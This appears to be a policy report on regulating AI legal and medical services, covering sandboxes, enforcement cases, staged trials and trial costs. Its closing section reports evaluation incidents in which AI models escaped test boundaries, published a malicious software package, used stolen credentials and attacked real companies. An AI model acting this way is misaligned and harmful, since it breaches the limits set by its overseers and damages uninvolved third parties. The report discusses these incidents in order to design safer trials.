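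The best-known American enforcement action over AI legal help concerned advertising. DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business claims, alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop making such claims without evidence. The commission finalized the order in early 2025.

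The case shows that a company could sell legal software for years without checking its quality. It does not show how often the software was wrong because, according to the commission, nobody had found out. This kind of action can also do little about companies that don't exaggerate their products' abilities. A chatbot sold with a warning not to treat it as a lawyer may give the same bad answers as one advertised as better than a lawyer, but its seller has made no false claim about its ability.

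Private lawsuits against DoNotPay have revealed little more. The draft report by the AI working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform lists two that raised the unauthorized practice of law (UPL). A court dismissed one, brought by the law firm MillerKing, because the firm lacked standing: it had not shown the kind of injury that would entitle it to sue. The dismissal left open whether the software practised law.

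### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raises the question more directly. Nippon Life (2026), an insurance company, filed it in federal court in Illinois on 4 March. The complaint gives one side's account, and no court has yet tested most of it.

According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against Nippon in January 2024 and gave up the right to pursue it further. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen the case, and the lawyer told her it was closed for good. She uploaded the reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT responded that the lawyer was trying to manipulate her emotionally. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. A judge denied the motion, writing that her second thoughts were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

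Dela Torre then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, in which she filed 44 motions and other requests within a year. Nippon puts its costs at about $300,000. It is seeking that amount, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practise law in Illinois. It claims that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court process and practised law without a licence.

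OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. In its motion, quoted by RTÉ, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a helpful tool and research aid" and points out that users agree not to rely on its output. It also argues that ChatGPT cannot have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product and intended the result through how it trained the model.

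Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of wanting "to have its cake and eat it too" by praising ChatGPT's legal help while describing it as a program that predicts words. The two positions are compatible because a tool can be useful without intending anything. Lack of intent is a weaker defence against the licensing claim, because the passages of the Illinois statute that Nippon quotes forbid unlicensed practice without mentioning intent.

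The court might still avoid the main question, because OpenAI could win on the ground that Nippon chose the wrong law. Kalish points out that Illinois has a 1917 law against companies providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI better. Nippon relied instead on an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. Both sides had filed their arguments by 9 October 2026, when the case was still pending.

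Even a complete victory for Nippon would not show how often chatbots cause such trouble. The dispute reached court because the party claiming harm was an insurance company that could afford a lawsuit. A tenant who lost a home after bad advice from a chatbot would seldom be able to sue.

The case is more useful as an example of harm that Utah's sandbox was not designed to find. Utah's three regulated harms are all harms to clients, so Nippon's legal bills and the court's wasted time would not have counted. Utah also compared new services with the help people could otherwise get, which it generally assumed was little or none. If the complaint is accurate, Dela Torre already had correct advice from a licensed lawyer, and ChatGPT persuaded her to distrust it. An audit of the finished motion would not have revealed that conversation. Checking citations would not have helped much either, because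 the complaint identifies just one invented case and Nippon's main objection is that the filings had no legitimate purpose.

### What Colorado, Texas and New York propose

In September 2025 Colorado's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which handles complaints about unlicensed practice, adopted a policy of not prosecuting certain makers of legal software. ABA Journal calls it the first of its kind. The Utah committee describes it as a three-year pilot with five conditions:

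- A lawyer supervises the service, or the provider has some other form of quality assurance.
- The provider clearly discloses that it is not a licensed lawyer.
- It explains its privacy and confidentiality practices.
- Users acknowledge what the service is and what its limits are.
- There is no evidence of misconduct, such as deceptive claims or harm to consumers.

The policy excludes matters involving incarceration, juvenile detention, safety or custodial decisions. Jessica Yates, who heads the Colorado office, told the Utah committee that providers must also take reasonable steps to limit errors and must not represent anyone. The imaginary eviction company could probably qualify if it checked its software's answers and left tenants to file their own papers.

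This is a safe harbour from only one regulator. The Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law Issue* (2026), dated 8 September, still warns that such services "could be engaged in the unauthorized practice of law", and explains that the office considers actual and potential harm when deciding whether to prosecute. A private party could still sue, as Nippon did. Colorado first considered changing the definition of law practice, but had trouble finding wording that allowed innovation and still protected consumers.

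IAALS, which published the model for Utah's sandbox, now also promotes this approach. Its toolkit for regulators, *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, presents such policies as "a pragmatic path forward" and argues that vague, inconsistent UPL rules hold back useful tools. Jessica Bednarz, who co-wrote the evaluation of Utah's sandbox, served on the group that developed Colorado's policy.

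Texas is more permissive. Its statute excludes software and websites from the definition of law practice if they carry a prominent notice that they cannot replace a lawyer's advice. It does not require a lawyer's involvement, quality checks or reports. Texas passed the law in 1999, after a federal judge had banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer, though the Utah draft calls the law recent. Texas has allowed the open release of legal software for more than 25 years, but because the law requires no reporting, that experience has not produced the data a regulator would need to judge the results. Legislators also had form-filling programs in mind, and a court might decide that a chatbot's personal advice is a service rather than a product like a book or a form.

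New York is considering restrictions instead. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* describes a bill that would forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. The Utah draft describes New York's proposal as a ban on legal advice from chatbots, which would be much broader. A chatbot that openly identified itself as software could still be allowed to give legal advice under the first version, but not under the second.

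Sateesh Nori, who works on legal services in New York, told the Utah committee that the legislation might shut down two tools Nori's organization had built. Roxanne AI helps tenants with poor housing conditions, and Depositron helps them recover security deposits. These problems usually involve too little money to interest a lawyer. A ban would be easiest to enforce against small, specialized tools like these, although general chatbots have far more users and may know less about New York housing law. As of late August 2026, the legislature had not settled the matter.

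### What Utah's working group wants

Utah's AI working group recommends going most of the way towards the Texas model. Its draft of 26 August 2026 would add a new exception to the state's UPL rule for legal services that people receive through technology, including AI. The provider would have to give conspicuous notice of three things:

1. The tool is not a lawyer and does not provide the same advice or service that a human lawyer could.
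2. Using it creates no attorney-client privilege, so what the user tells it is not confidential and could become evidence in a lawsuit.
3. It can make mistakes and is no substitute for advice from a licensed lawyer.

| | Colorado | Texas | Utah draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | The regulator declines to prosecute | Qualifying software is not law practice | The service is lawful even if it is law practice |
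| Quality control | A lawyer's supervision or other quality assurance | None | None, though the draft asks whether to require a lawyer |
| Excluded subjects | Incarceration, juvenile detention, safety, custodial decisions | None | None |
| Effect of evidence of harm | The provider can lose protection | None stated | None on the exception, but other legal remedies remain |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | No end date |

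The draft rule excludes no legal subjects, which is surprising given that Utah's Supreme Court had closed the sandbox to for-profit immigration companies because of the risk to clients. A company could sell an immigration chatbot to anyone in Utah as long as it displayed the three notices, without showing the court its work first or reporting its results afterwards.

The court had not asked the group to study the surge in AI-assisted court filings, which other bodies are examining. The group's work therefore left out some of the best available evidence on what happens when people use these tools unsupervised.

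### Can a disclaimer prevent bad advice?

One objection to a notice is that it doesn't change the advice. If the software picks the wrong defence, the tenant loses despite the warning. Users may also ignore it. Owens and colleagues found Reddit users acting on AI advice because it sounded like a lawyer's. Dela Torre rejected a warning from her lawyer that was much more specific than any disclaimer could be.

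Nippon's complaint states that on 29 October 2025 OpenAI prohibited the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. This change to the terms of use did not by itself change what the software produced. When Escher and colleagues put homeowners' requests to a range of models, including the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the models still gave advice on stopping a foreclosure, which reviewers criticized.

The working group replies that the present ban does not prevent bad advice either. People already use chatbots for legal problems, and regulators rarely intervene. The ban mainly deters cautious organizations, such as legal aid groups that cannot afford a lawsuit. An exception would let them build better tools, and users of every tool would at least get a warning. The draft rule also preserves consumers' other legal remedies, so a company that harmed someone could not use the exception to escape a lawsuit.

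This is a good argument against keeping an unenforced ban, but it doesn't show that disclaimers are enough. The working group itself doubted that people without lawyers could afford to sue. Lucian Pera, a specialist in legal ethics, also warned the group that many AI tools come with broad liability waivers. He thought some might violate state consumer protection law and urged the group to examine whether courts would enforce them. If courts did, much of the protection the draft relies on would disappear.

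The notice about confidentiality is probably the most useful of the three, because people may not already know the information and can easily act on it. A tenant who reads it might leave a damaging admission out of the chat. The notice is somewhat more cautious than the law requires, but that does little harm. In 2026 a federal court in New York held that conversations with the chatbot Claude had no attorney-client privilege, because Claude is not an attorney. But a federal court in Michigan and a state court in New York protected some AI material under a separate rule that covers a person's preparation for a lawsuit.

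A general warning about mistakes applies equally to every answer, so it is less useful than a specific one such as "Check the deadline on your court papers before relying on this date," which would give a tenant something to do. Colorado's condition that a provider take steps to reduce errors goes further because it applies to the software itself and does not depend on the user reading a warning.

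### After the sandbox

The working group concluded that the sandbox had provided "useful but limited insight" into legal technology and that developments outside it had provided more. It advised other states that want a sandbox to design the data system with academic help before opening, hire more than two people, and bring in technical and legal specialists when needed. It did not recommend continuing Utah's sandbox to prepare for software that might one day handle cases without a lawyer.

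The group is right that regulators learned more about demand from open release, which showed that thousands of people were willing to take a chatbot's draft to federal court. Open release has revealed much less about quality, because federal records don't show which model a person used, what it produced or whether the person would have done better without it. A regulator would need to know all three to decide which services to allow, and the draft rule wouldn't provide that information either.

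The group preferred a permanent rule to another standing order because a rule goes through public comment and gives companies more certainty. It was due to discuss the draft on 2 September 2026. The draft would then go to the state bar's enforcement staff and to public comment before the Utah Supreme Court decided whether to adopt it.

The draft also raises the possibility of Utah later licensing fully autonomous legal software, with help from the state's executive-branch AI office. But the draft's own exception would remove most of the reason to apply, because a company could already sell such software by posting three notices. With a licence, the company would perhaps no longer have to tell customers that its product cannot do what a lawyer does, but it would gain little else.

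## Supervised trials designed for AI services

Utah opened its legal sandbox before capable chatbots existed, and lawyers did most of the work it supervised. Regulators in Britain and Utah have since set up programmes designed for AI. These differ in which rules they lift, who checks the software's work, and what must happen before the software may do more on its own.

### Garfield.Law

The law in England and Wales reserves certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else, for authorized people and firms. It has no general ban on unlicensed legal advice. A software company can therefore advise a tenant without authorization, but needs authorization to conduct the tenant's court case.

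In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm it had allowed to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract, and the software checks whether the client has a claim, whether the time limit for suing has passed and whether the debtor seems solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor still doesn't pay, it can issue a claim, respond to a defence, apply for a default judgment and prepare the documents for trial.

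The SRA did not describe any waiver for Garfield. It spent eight months satisfying itself that an AI service could meet the ordinary rules for law firms, and it highlighted these safeguards:

- The software cannot propose case law, because language models often invent cases.
- It takes a step only if the client has approved it.
- The firm has procedures for checking quality, keeping information confidential and avoiding conflicts of interest.
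- The firm watches claims more closely during the launch phase.
- Named solicitors are responsible for everything the software produces and anything that goes wrong.
- The firm carries at least the minimum insurance that every regulated law firm must have.

The bar on case law protects clients better than a warning that AI can make mistakes, because it removes one kind of mistake altogether. It suits small debt claims, which often depend on an invoice and what the parties agreed, but it would severely limit a tool for more complicated disputes. The client's approval offers less protection, because a plumber can confirm that a customer owes £900 but probably can't tell whether the reply to a defence is legally sound. The solicitors' liability is therefore important. A client harmed by Garfield has an identifiable professional to hold responsible and an insurer behind the firm, while a user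 of a chatbot sold with a disclaimer may have neither.

Garfield also planned its own staged launch. Its co-founder Philip Young, an experienced litigator, began by checking every document the software generated in live claims. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results. Almost a year later, *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reported that a lawyer was still checking every document created with a language model before it went out. Young said that lawyers seldom needed to change anything and that human review might soon add more risk than it removed.

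He may be right, but he gave Thomas no figures. The firm could easily test the claim by counting how often lawyers changed a draft and asking an independent reviewer whether each change fixed a mistake or introduced one. Utah never collected this correction rate from its software providers. According to the UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab*, the SRA agreed monitoring arrangements with Garfield, so it could ask for the rate. By Young's account, though, the move from full checking to sampling depends on his own confidence, not a published standard.

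The results so far come mostly from the company. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* reports that clients had started more than 600 claims and that Garfield had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. The Law Gazette covered Garfield's first trial win, in which a freelancer used the service to pursue unpaid fees from a hospitality business and contest a counterclaim. A human barrister argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and the judgment is unpublished. This evidence shows that people use the service and that it can take a claim to trial, but not how many claims failed or should never have been sent.

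A mistake by Garfield can hurt the person its client is suing. A debtor who ignores a mistaken claim may lose by default without anyone examining the claim. Garfield discloses in its letters before action that they come from an AI system, which is fair to recipients but doesn't help them judge whether they owe the money. Young argues that defendants benefit from receiving properly presented claims, and many probably do. The SRA could check whether they do by reviewing a sample of the default judgments in Garfield's cases.

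The SRA has since authorized LawFairy, which assesses eligibility for visas and citizenship. Its software applies coded rules, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant is credible, go to a person. Sönke Lund, a lawyer quoted by Thomas, warned that the software might not recognize when someone's circumstances fall under an exception that nobody had coded. Utah's court closed its sandbox to for-profit companies that mainly offer immigration services, while the SRA let one in after authorizing it "in the same way we authorise any law firm". The SRA's decision is defensible because a program that follows fixed rules is easier to test than a human adviser or a chatbot. But, as with Rasa's expungement tool, a wrong finding of ineligibility could easily go unnoticed.

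### Britain's advisory sandbox

Most English legal AI companies can avoid authorization. In a response to a parliamentary committee, the British government gave four examples of companies using AI to widen access to justice. Rose (2026), in *Government highlights unregulated firms aiding justice with AI*, reports that three of them are unregulated: the divorce service amicable, the employment law service Valla, and Contend, whose AI assistant explains users' rights and helps them prepare documents. The fourth is LawFairy. England therefore allows both open release and authorization, and a company can often choose between them by deciding which tasks to offer.

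Valla also has the closest English equivalent to a place in Utah's sandbox. In April 2025 the SRA gave it a two-year waiver so that solicitors it employs could carry out AI-assisted claims management, according to the SRA's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Valla is an unregulated company, and without the waiver the SRA's rules for solicitors would have limited what they could do there.

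The British government's new programme, the AI Growth Lab for legal services, is much larger but offers participants less. It opened for applications on 3 August 2026. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the lab planned to take around 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months. Four regulators take part: the SRA; the Council for Licensed Conveyancers, which regulates specialist property lawyers; the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law; and the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators.

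The Legal Services AI Growth Lab is an advisory sandbox, which gives participants guidance from regulators but does not waive any rules. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* quotes the justice ministry as saying that the lab "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law". The UK government's *AI Growth Lab* notice also rules out funding, a safe harbour and letters of comfort, in which a regulator indicates that it does not expect to take action.

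The government gives two invented examples of the kind of help it has in mind. In one, a conveyancing firm tests a tool that reads a home seller's documents and flags problems for the firm's conveyancer. In the other, a large law firm asks three regulators at once whether it may train AI on old client files. Both tools assist professionals, so neither example would produce evidence on how members of the public fare when they use software without a professional.

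An advisory sandbox makes more sense in England than in Utah. Where the law already permits most services, a company's main problem may be working out what the rules require, and talking to four regulators can solve that. Advice would not have helped the hypothetical eviction company in Utah, because the ban on unlicensed practice would have prevented it from launching even if it understood the rules.

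Regulators should be able to learn about their own rules from the lab. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* lists among its aims finding unintended barriers in those rules and learning what good oversight of AI looks like. The Legal Services Board goes further and describes the lab as a chance to test products "in real-world conditions under regulatory supervision". But the lab's support consists of discussions and clarification, and the public descriptions set out no common measures of accuracy, client outcomes or harm. In its earlier response to the government, the SRA had asked that any legal sandbox have "red lines" protecting consumers and gather evidence that the whole market could learn from.

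The government was due to choose participants by 30 October 2026 and begin work on 2 November. No list of participants appears to be public. On 20 November, Закон і Бізнес (2026), a Ukrainian legal newspaper, reported that the British government had promised the first results within weeks. Results published that early could describe the participants and their questions but could hardly show how their services affected clients. The scheme closes on 30 July 2027, two weeks before Utah's legal sandbox does.

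### Utah's AI office

Utah's executive branch runs a separate programme that can relax rules in any industry. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of its commerce department, signs "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies and the agencies that would normally regulate them. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, an agreement can set the restitution owed to users, give the company time to correct a violation before facing penalties, limit civil fines, and include terms specific to the technology. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that companies can operate under these arrangements for one to three years.

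The office had signed three agreements by January 2026. One covers ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, and another covers Dentacor, which helps diagnose certain dental conditions. The third allows the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI.

Negotiating each agreement separately lets the office match the conditions to each service's risks. A chatbot that talks to a suicidal teenager needs a way to bring in a person immediately, while a dental tool might need a comparison with dentists' readings of the same images. Utah's legal sandbox instead applied much the same reporting rules to services with the same innovation level, such as a contract reviewer and an eviction adviser. However, separate agreements take a lot of work and make results hard to compare.

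The office may also be temporary. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), it would close on a date set by statute unless the legislature extended it. When the AI working group of the court's reform committee considered working with the office, the group noted the office's expertise and its faster way of dealing with consumer harm.

### Prescription renewals in three phases

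The Doctronic pilot, launched in January 2026, is the clearest example of a trial in which professionals check the first cases before software acts alone. A patient with a chronic condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes asks the system to renew a drug a licensed provider has already prescribed. The AI either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. The AI may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

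Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every AI decision afterwards. The contract does not indicate that anyone will check decisions beforehand.
3. For the rest of the 12-month agreement, there is a monthly review.

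In the first phase, Doctronic must report to the state every month how many requests it received, how many it accepted and refused, and what the supervising doctor decided in each case. These reports show the state how often the doctor overrules the software.

Under the same plan, a housing lawyer would check the answers of the imaginary eviction company's first 250 tenants before the tenants filed them. Lawyers would review the next 1,000 after filing. This second phase would need a review deadline, because a lawyer who finds a missing defence within a few days may be able to amend the answer, but a month later the tenant may already have been evicted. Prescription reviews also need a deadline, because a doctor can cancel a dangerous prescription only if the review happens soon enough.

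Published accounts disagree about the size of the first phase. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in a medical journal, reports that doctors review the first 250 patients, as does Healthesystems. The law firm Hooper Lundy, in *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), says they review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The difference is large because the pilot covers 192 drugs. If the limit is 250 patients in total and each renews one drug, doctors will review an average of 1.3 renewals per drug in the first phase. They might check dozens of renewals of a common blood pressure drug and none of a rarer, riskier one. A limit for each drug class would prevent most of this imbalance.

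Either way, these accounts define the phases by the number of cases doctors review, not by results. They don't specify how many disagreements should stop the software from advancing. The Utah court left the same gap in its legal sandbox by never setting a threshold for harm.

### What the doctors found

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare, which cautions that the sample was small.

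The 9% disagreement rate is the most useful figure from the pilot so far. If the software moved to the second phase without improving, and each of the next 1,000 patients made one request, it would approve about 720 renewals. Doctors would later object to about 65 of them, after the pharmacies had already received them. Some objections would concern a missing test result or a cautious doctor's preference, and few might involve real danger. The state would want to know which were dangerous before letting the software continue, so a breakdown of the disagreements by seriousness would be more useful than a higher agreement rate.

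The real rate of disagreement could be higher because the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. They also reviewed recommendations the AI had already made, and people often accept suggestions they might not have reached themselves. Utah's legal sandbox used a better method, blind audits by outside lawyers. A similar test here would give an independent doctor the patient's information without the AI's recommendation, then compare the doctor's decision with the AI's. The state office has begun an independent review, which should be more informative than the company's figures.

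Even these limited results show why a real trial is worth running. Before the pilot, Doctronic published a study in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99% of cases. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the study impressed Utah's commerce department, but it tested urgent-care video and phone consultations, not prescription renewals. When doctors checked the AI's work on renewals, the task Utah was authorizing, they agreed with it less often. The two percentages measure different things, so the drop doesn't prove that the earlier study was misleading, but nobody could have inferred the renewal figure from that study.

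According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, the pilot is meant to automate routine renewals while keeping the safety and quality that patients expect. As long as a doctor checks every renewal, the pilot can mostly show whether the software and the doctors meet that standard together. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle described the arrangement as having "doctors in the loop" while the AI was "still doing all the work". The pilot does not test whether the AI can do the work without doctors until the second phase.

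The pilot was still in its first phase when the state published the five-month results. The agreement lasts only 12 months (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), so slow enrolment could use up the time meant for the later phases. Extending the trial would be better than rushing those phases. GovTech expected the office to track measures including refill times, whether patients keep taking their medicine, satisfaction, safety, cost and workflow. Most of these need months of follow-up, and measuring whether the AI agrees with a doctor is not a substitute for them.

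### The medical board objects

Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office on 20 April 2026, recommending that it suspend the pilot. The board warned that automated renewals bypassed important clinical safeguards. The office replied that a human doctor was still reviewing every recommendation, and kept the pilot running. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board with its concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

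The office's reply answers the objection for the first phase but not for the later ones. At a renewal visit, a doctor can notice a new symptom or a drug that has stopped working, which a check on the AI's paperwork may miss. But the AI should be compared with how doctors renew prescriptions now, and many renewals involve no visit. The Utah AI office took this approach in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) on whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records. It compared the benefits of those records with the information that doctors across the country normally have when they renew a prescription. Utah's court adopted the same baseline for legal services. The comparison would be more convincing with a count of how often ordinary renewals go wrong.

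Board members told Medical Economics (2026) that the pilot had blindsided them, even though the state's professional licensing division was a party to the agreement. The division had evidently signed without consulting its experts. This was a serious omission, because doctors who help choose the stopping rules in advance are more likely to accept the results.

### European, Texan and federal rules

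The European Union's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox where companies can develop and test AI systems before selling them, as Thomas notes. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set August 2026 as the deadline. Companies that follow their agreed testing plan in good faith avoid fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage they cause.

The Act also permits some real-world testing outside a sandbox for systems it classes as high-risk. The company must have an approved plan, normally obtain the informed consent of the people involved, and be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. The reversibility condition is useful for legal services because it would favour testing AI on contract reviews over eviction filings. But the high-risk category for justice covers tools that help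 judges and arbitrators, so most advice chatbots for the public fall outside these testing rules.

Texas's AI law took effect in January 2026 and created a sandbox in which companies can test AI for up to 36 months without a licence or other permission that state law would normally require. They must report quarterly on performance, risks and feedback, and the law's bans on harmful uses of AI still apply. A maker of legal software has little reason to join, because Texas already excludes such software from its definition of law practice if the software carries a notice.

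The proposed federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal regulations. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. The Act would not help the eviction company, because the ban on unlicensed legal practice is state law.

### Which gaps the newer designs close

| Programme | What it lifts | Who checks the work | What leads to the next stage |
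|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's legal sandbox | The ban on unlicensed practice and Rule 5.4 | Outside lawyers in a few audits; otherwise mainly providers' data and complaints | Closed cases and a satisfactory audit, but no permanent licence |
| Garfield.Law | Nothing | The firm's own lawyers, with monitoring by the SRA | The founder's confidence |
| AI Growth Lab | Nothing | Four regulators give advice | No further stage; the scheme ends after nine months |
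| Doctronic | Limits on software renewing prescriptions | Doctronic's doctors, with an independent review under way | The number of patients or prescriptions |

Garfield and Doctronic both start with a professional between the software and the public, who can catch mistakes that a client or patient would not notice. Utah's legal sandbox relied much more on client complaints. Both companies also record how often the professional disagrees with the software, though only Doctronic's record is public. The early checking is expensive, but its cost falls as the software advances. Utah's court, by contrast, found it hard to keep paying for audits of established providers.

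None of the programmes in the table includes a comparison group. Doctronic could add one by comparing its patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way, using pharmacy records to see who ran out of medicine. Garfield's records could be compared with those of small businesses that sued without help.

Garfield's authorization has no built-in end, which solves the problem of what happens after a successful trial, but Doctronic still has that problem. Another Utah programme, the state's general regulatory sandbox for business, has a rule that would help. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a company must report any incident that harms a consumer's health, safety or finances, and the state can remove it at once if it fails to. Within 30 days of leaving, the company must also describe all the harm, lawsuits and complaints that arose from its trial. The agencies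 that normally regulate it then have 30 days to recommend any legal changes in writing.

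## Arguments for and against staged trials of advanced AI

Regulators of any new technology face the Collingridge dilemma. At first they can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, people depend on it and change is hard. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) presents the Act as one answer, which is to regulate early. But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of imposing pointless requirements while missing the most important dangers.

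A staged trial is meant to produce the missing information while exposing few people to risk. Suppose the imaginary eviction program gives seriously wrong advice to 2% of tenants, and nobody knows it yet. Under a ban, the program would harm no one, but nobody would learn whether tenants do worse without it. Under open release, it might reach 100,000 tenants in a year and harm about 2,000. In a staged trial, lawyers might review 20 cases, then 300, then 3,000, and end the trial after any stage in which they found a serious error. The program would have a one in three chance of failing the first stage and would almost certainly fail the second. If the lawyers caught every serious error, the program would harm four or five tenants on average before the trial ended.

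Waiting also does harm. If a good program would cut the share of tenants who choose the wrong defence from 20% to 5%, 150 of every 1,000 tenants who go without it during the trial make an avoidable mistake.

### What the stages would prove and cost

At Utah's audit price of $2,000 for 20 files, the three stages would cost $332,000.

| Cases reviewed, with no serious error | Upper 95% limit on the error rate | Cost of review |
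|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | $2,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $300,000 |

Lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many cases under the rule of three. A company charging the sandbox average of $162 per service would earn $486,000 from the 3,000 clients in the last stage and spend more than 60% of that revenue on review. At Rasa's price of $500, it would spend 20% of its revenue on review.

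The company might have to repeat the final stage whenever it changed the model, which would cost $1.2 million a year for four updates. It could save money by running the new model on the 3,000 old cases and asking lawyers to read only those in which the advice had changed. If 5% had changed, the review would cost $15,000. But the old cases contain only what tenants told the old model, so this review wouldn't show whether the new one asks worse questions.

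Requiring a perfect record can also fail a program that is well within the limit. A program that made a serious error once in 2,000 cases would have half the error rate that the 0.1% limit allows, but only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without one. A fairer rule would allow one error in a trial of about 4,750 cases, which would support the same limit. The regulator would have to choose that rule before the trial, because a company that could add cases after each failure might continue until the results looked acceptable.

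A large AI company could easily afford $300,000, but a 0.1% limit would still allow many serious errors in a widely used product. *Regulating AI in the Delivery of Consumer-Facing Legal Services* (Bednarz and Byram, 2025) states that ChatGPT reportedly had about 800 million weekly users in April 2025. If one user in 100 asked it a legal question in a given week, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 8,000 serious errors that week. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require reviewing about three million cases, which would cost $300 million.

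These calculations describe an ideal trial. A real one depends on six conditions:

1. Providers need the permission that the trial offers.
2. The regulator can limit harm, and someone can repair it.
3. People notice harm soon and can trace it to its cause.
4. The company later sells the same system that it tested.
5. Errors do not strike all users at once.
6. The results decide who may continue.

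### Providers need the permission

A company will accept supervision only if it gets something in return, and many software companies found they could do without Utah's sandbox. The largest AI companies need a state's permission even less. Bednarz and Byram report that many of the regulators, judges and developers at a November 2024 IAALS meeting thought Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were already giving legal advice and were very unlikely to be prosecuted for it. Bednarz and Byram also warn that limits on risky subjects could paralyse legal aid groups while the big companies ignored the limits. A voluntary trial has a similar weakness, since it would mostly attract providers that were already careful.

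Ahern expects the EU's AI sandboxes to have trouble attracting companies too. Participation is voluntary, the sandboxes cannot relax the law, and a product that completes a trial is not presumed to comply with the law. A company worried about confidentiality can instead follow technical standards and go through the ordinary conformity assessment.

Cross-border trials might help by offering firms a larger market, but few firms reached testing when financial regulators tried them. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, reports that 38 firms applied to an international network's first round in 2020. They had to satisfy each country's entry criteria, and only nine were accepted. Two reached live testing, and the network has not run another round.

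The simplest solution is to make the trial compulsory. In his June essay, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing for every model above a certain level of computing power. A national government could impose this requirement on the whole industry, though a state court could not.

### The trial can limit and repair harm

A small first stage protects the public only if a failure harms nobody except the participants. Eviction software comes fairly close to meeting this condition, because its mistakes mainly affect the tenant and the landlord. However, an AI system that can act on the internet may harm people outside the trial.

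That happened during safety tests of Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that ran the test environment.

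In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry from which programmers install Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

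Other test boundaries failed in different ways. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately allowed it to access.

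These were hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often a legal chatbot would do anything similar. But they show that a regulator cannot assume a trial with 20 participants can harm at most 20 people. If the eviction program could send emails or file court papers by itself, the trial would need limits on those actions as well as on the number of tenants.

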